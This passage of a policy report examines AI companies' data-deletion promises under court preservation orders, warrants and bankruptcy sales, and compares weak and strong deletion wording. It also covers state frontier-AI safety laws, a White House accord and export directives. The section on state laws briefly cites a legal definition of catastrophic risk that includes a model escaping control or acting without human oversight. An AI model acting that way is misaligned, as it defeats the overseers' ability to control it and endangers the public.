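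US courts have come close to ordering this. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a site that helped people find pirated films and kept no logs of its visitors. Parties generally don't have to create new documents for discovery, but a magistrate judge in Los Angeles reasoned that the visitors' data already existed briefly in the server's working memory. She ordered the site to start saving it, with visitors' internet addresses masked, and a district judge upheld the order. TorrentSpy then blocked American visitors.

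Prompts sent under zero data retention also pass through working memory, so a plaintiff could use the same argument against an AI company. The argument might well fail, because the district judge in *Bunnell* warned that the ruling did not require every litigant to save such data, and a judge would have to weigh the privacy of customers who had paid not to have their data kept. In the New York Times case, Magistrate Judge Wang did not require zero-retention traffic to be saved.

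An order to log one suspect's account is easier to justify than an order to log every user's. In 2021 Swiss authorities made Proton Mail, an encrypted email service that did not record users' internet addresses by default, start recording them for a French climate activist. Encryption still protected the content of the activist's emails. A company that stores no conversations can therefore truthfully say it has no past ones to hand over, but it should not promise that it will never have to record future ones.

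### Contract terms for the day a demand arrives

A contract can settle in advance how an AI company will respond to an outside demand. A useful set of terms would oblige the company to:

- tell the customer before it hands anything over, or as soon as a gag order ends
- object to a demand when it has reasonable legal grounds
- offer the narrowest response that would satisfy the demand, and delete any extra data it had to keep once the duty ends
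- transfer the data only to a buyer that accepts the same terms

These terms work best against subpoenas and broad discovery requests, where the other side may accept less than it asked for and the customer may want to go to court itself. They also force a company to act early. If OpenAI's contracts had obliged it to propose a narrow response, its lawyers would have had to bring Wang a firm offer in January 2025.

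The word "reasonable" matters because a company that had to fight every valid warrant would waste money and obstruct the police. The successor clause also needs careful drafting, because American bankruptcy law often overrides clauses that forbid the transfer of a contract. A clause that binds the buyer is more likely to be enforced, although the bankrupt company may still abandon the contract.

After the June export directive, Spencer Fane's lawyers suggested contract terms to cover government orders that withdraw a model. The supplier would state that no export directive was pending against its models and promise to tell customers promptly if that changed. If an order withdrew a model, the customer's deadlines would pause, its fees would fall, and the supplier would have to help it move to another model. The customer could also use a competitor's model during the outage, even if its contract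 was exclusive.

Notice would have been little help to users on 12 June, because they lost access less than five hours after the Commerce Secretary's letter arrived. A tested plan for switching models would have helped them much more.

Ordinary users cannot negotiate, but a company can put the same duties into its standard terms and state that users may enforce them. It would also have to give up the right to change those terms for conversations it already holds.

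### A deletion promise in two versions

Precise wording helps people who have no negotiated contract. A weak version of the usual deletion promise might read:

> We delete your chats within 30 days, except where we need to keep them for legal, security or business reasons.

A strong version takes more words:

> When you delete a chat, we erase it within 30 days. We keep it longer only if a law or court order requires us to, or for up to 90 days if our safety system flags that chat for serious misuse. We store chats kept under a law or order separately, use them for nothing else, and erase them within 30 days after the duty ends. If anyone demands your chats, we tell you before we respond. If an order stops us deleting many users' chats, we announce it within seven days. If the law forbids us to tell you, we tell you as soon as it allows. If our business is sold, your chats go only to a buyer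 who accepts this promise in writing, and you get 60 days to delete them first. Any change to this promise applies only to chats you write afterwards.

The two versions lead to different results in four situations:

| What happens | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| A judge orders the company to preserve all chats | Deletion stops. The company has not promised to tell users or to erase the backlog by any date | Deletion stops. Users hear within seven days, and the company must erase the backlog within 30 days after its duty ends |
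| Police bring a warrant for one account | Police get whatever the company still stores, and the user may never know | Police get the same data, but the user hears first, or when a gag order ends |
| The company goes bankrupt and sells its chats | The promise does not mention buyers, so the chats can go to the highest bidder | The buyer must accept the promise and users can delete first, unless a judge approves other terms |
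| The company adopts a rule to store every chat for safety monitoring | "Security reasons" may cover the rule, so the company need not change the promise | The company must publish a new promise, which covers only later chats |

The strong version does not defeat any court order. Its erasure deadline would not have made OpenAI erase its backlog of preserved chats in September 2025, because the agreement that ended the general order still required the company to keep them. Its exception for laws would also cover a statute that made safety monitoring compulsory. Shortening the 30 days would do more to limit what a warrant can reach. Someone who deletes ten chats a day has about 300 awaiting erasure under a 30-day rule and about 70 under a seven-day rule.

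In a bankruptcy, a sale would require a privacy ombudsman if it broke the strong promise, but not under the weak wording. The strong version's last sentence also makes it harder for a company to rewrite its policy shortly before filing. Even a company losing millions of dollars a month may have time for the 60 days. Character.AI expected 80 days between its filing and the completion of the sale, so it could have started the 60 days at once without delaying the sale.

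Few users will read a detailed commitment, so a company also needs an honest short version, such as "We delete your chats within 30 days unless a law, a court order or a safety alert stops us." The detailed commitment exposes the company to more legal risk because a regulator can check each number in it. That risk makes the promise worth more to users, and it also explains why companies prefer looser wording.

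### Transparency reports and auditors

When a company publishes the number of government demands it receives, gradual changes become visible, although publication cannot stop any of the demands. These reports would be more useful if they also showed how many demands the company contested, how many users each one affected and how often the company volunteered data.

Secret orders are the main gap. British law bars companies from revealing a technical capability notice, even to legislative bodies such as the US Congress, according to FIPR. The public learned about the notice Apple received from a leak. Some companies publish a "warrant canary", a regularly renewed statement that they have received no secret order of a certain kind, and remove it if they receive one. American courts have not settled whether a government could force a company to leave a false statement up.

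An auditor can check the published figures against a company's internal records. An auditor with access to OpenAI's storage could have checked within weeks whether the company was obeying the preservation order, and the judge might not have faced a sanctions motion a year later.

Auditors can only measure a company against what it promised. A company whose policy lets it keep chats for "business reasons" would easily pass an audit. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and may limit what the auditor can publish, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their evaluators. An auditor also has no power to refuse a government's demand.

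### What three state laws make binding

California, New York and Illinois have turned some of AI companies' voluntary safety practices into law. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
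| Published safety framework that the company must follow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the Californian law, defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A company that ignores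 its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can face a penalty, but only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

The laws let the company decide most of the framework's content, including which abilities count as dangerous and which safeguards to apply. The company can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. All three laws allow such a change. The laws do not cover promises to delete chats or keep them out of training.

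The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million, which is 1% of the most that Anthropic's Pentagon agreement could have paid in a year. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million.

New York's legislators dropped third-party audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois included them, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and from tying payment to the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted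 documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

Developers sell the same models across the country, so the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### When a federal order conflicts with a state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law, or a valid order issued under one, overrides conflicting state law. An order that exceeds an agency's powers does not, but a company threatened with criminal penalties will usually comply before challenging it.

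A federal contract is a harder case, because a contract is not a law. California settled the question in the government's favour by making SB 53 inapplicable where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. The exceptions in the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover academic research and two research bodies, and the Illinois senate's version has no exception for federal contracts. In those states the government would have to rely on rulings such as *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that state liability rules can give way to design requirements the military has approved.

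All three laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. Companies may redact their published documents for national security or to comply with federal law, so a secret federal order could stay hidden. The company would have to describe the kind of information it removed as far as the secrecy allowed.

Congress could replace state laws on frontier AI safety. According to Spencer Fane, a discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026 would have suspended those laws for three years and imposed federal rules on transparency and verification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration also opposes state AI laws, but Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July.

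### The White House Accord

The administration's alternative is a voluntary agreement, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The text acknowledges that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

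The Accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have now accepted. By 31 December each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

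Under the Accord, the companies are due to hire auditors a year before Illinois's audit duty begins, which is an advantage. But none of its dated steps requires them to publish the auditors' findings, and a company that misses a date faces no fine. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices broken promises.

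The government has informal power over the signatories because it buys their products and the Commerce Department has reserved the right to bring back export controls on Anthropic's models. How firmly the Accord binds a company may therefore depend on how much officials care about a particular promise. The Accord offers no protection against the government itself, because the administration that oversees it also issued the export directive.

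### Which overrides a good design should allow

A promise that overrode every court order would shield wrongdoers, including the company that made it. OpenAI was the defendant in the New York Times case, so an absolute promise to delete data would have let it destroy evidence against itself. Police also warn that encryption they cannot get past hampers investigations of serious crimes such as child sexual abuse.

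A well-designed commitment should yield to a demand when a judge has reviewed the demand under a published law, the demand covers no more people than its purpose requires, and those people can find out about it and object, if necessary after the fact. When someone's life is in danger, the company should be able to act immediately and explain afterwards.

A warrant for a named suspect's account passes this test. Wang's preservation order came from a judge and served a good purpose, but it covered nearly every consumer, and a narrower order should have replaced it much sooner. Paying creditors is a legitimate aim, but it does not justify giving a stranger someone's intimate chats without the user's consent. The first British order to Apple does worst on the test because it was secret and covered users worldwide.

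A company that stores no conversations cannot hand them over even under a justified warrant, and some people will object to that. Most people accept a similar loss of evidence from telephone companies, which do not record every call in case the police later want one. The comparison is weaker for AI models because they can help carry out an attack as well as discuss it. That is a good reason to keep some safety monitoring even where a company stores no conversations.

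### What could have helped against the export directive or the Pentagon

Deletion and encryption would not have helped in either dispute, because neither was about stored conversations. Contract terms could have reduced the export directive's effect on customers by providing for lower fees and a tested replacement, but they could not have kept Fable 5 available.

The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a proposal by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski for countries that depend on American models. They recommend running such models locally, out of reach of a "foreign kill switch", and negotiating guarantees of access between governments. A local copy would keep working after the developer cut off access to its own servers. But exporting the copy might require an American licence, and each extra copy increases the risk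 of theft.

Local copies also weaken usage restrictions, as the Pentagon's use of Claude on its own systems showed. Running a model locally protects a foreign hospital from the US government, but it would also leave the developer unable to stop a foreign army from misusing the model.

The state laws would not have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon either. Even if Anthropic had written its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare into its framework under California's SB 53, the law would not have applied where those bans strictly conflicted with a federal contract. Anthropic could also have rewritten the framework to remove the bans.

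Federal legislation could have changed both outcomes. Congress could let the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model for a few days, then require the department to show a judge its evidence, consider narrower measures and give the developer a chance to fix the problem. Congress could also set limits on the two uses that would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, even under a contract for "any lawful use". An inspector with security clearance would have to check that the military obeyed these limits and report to Congress.
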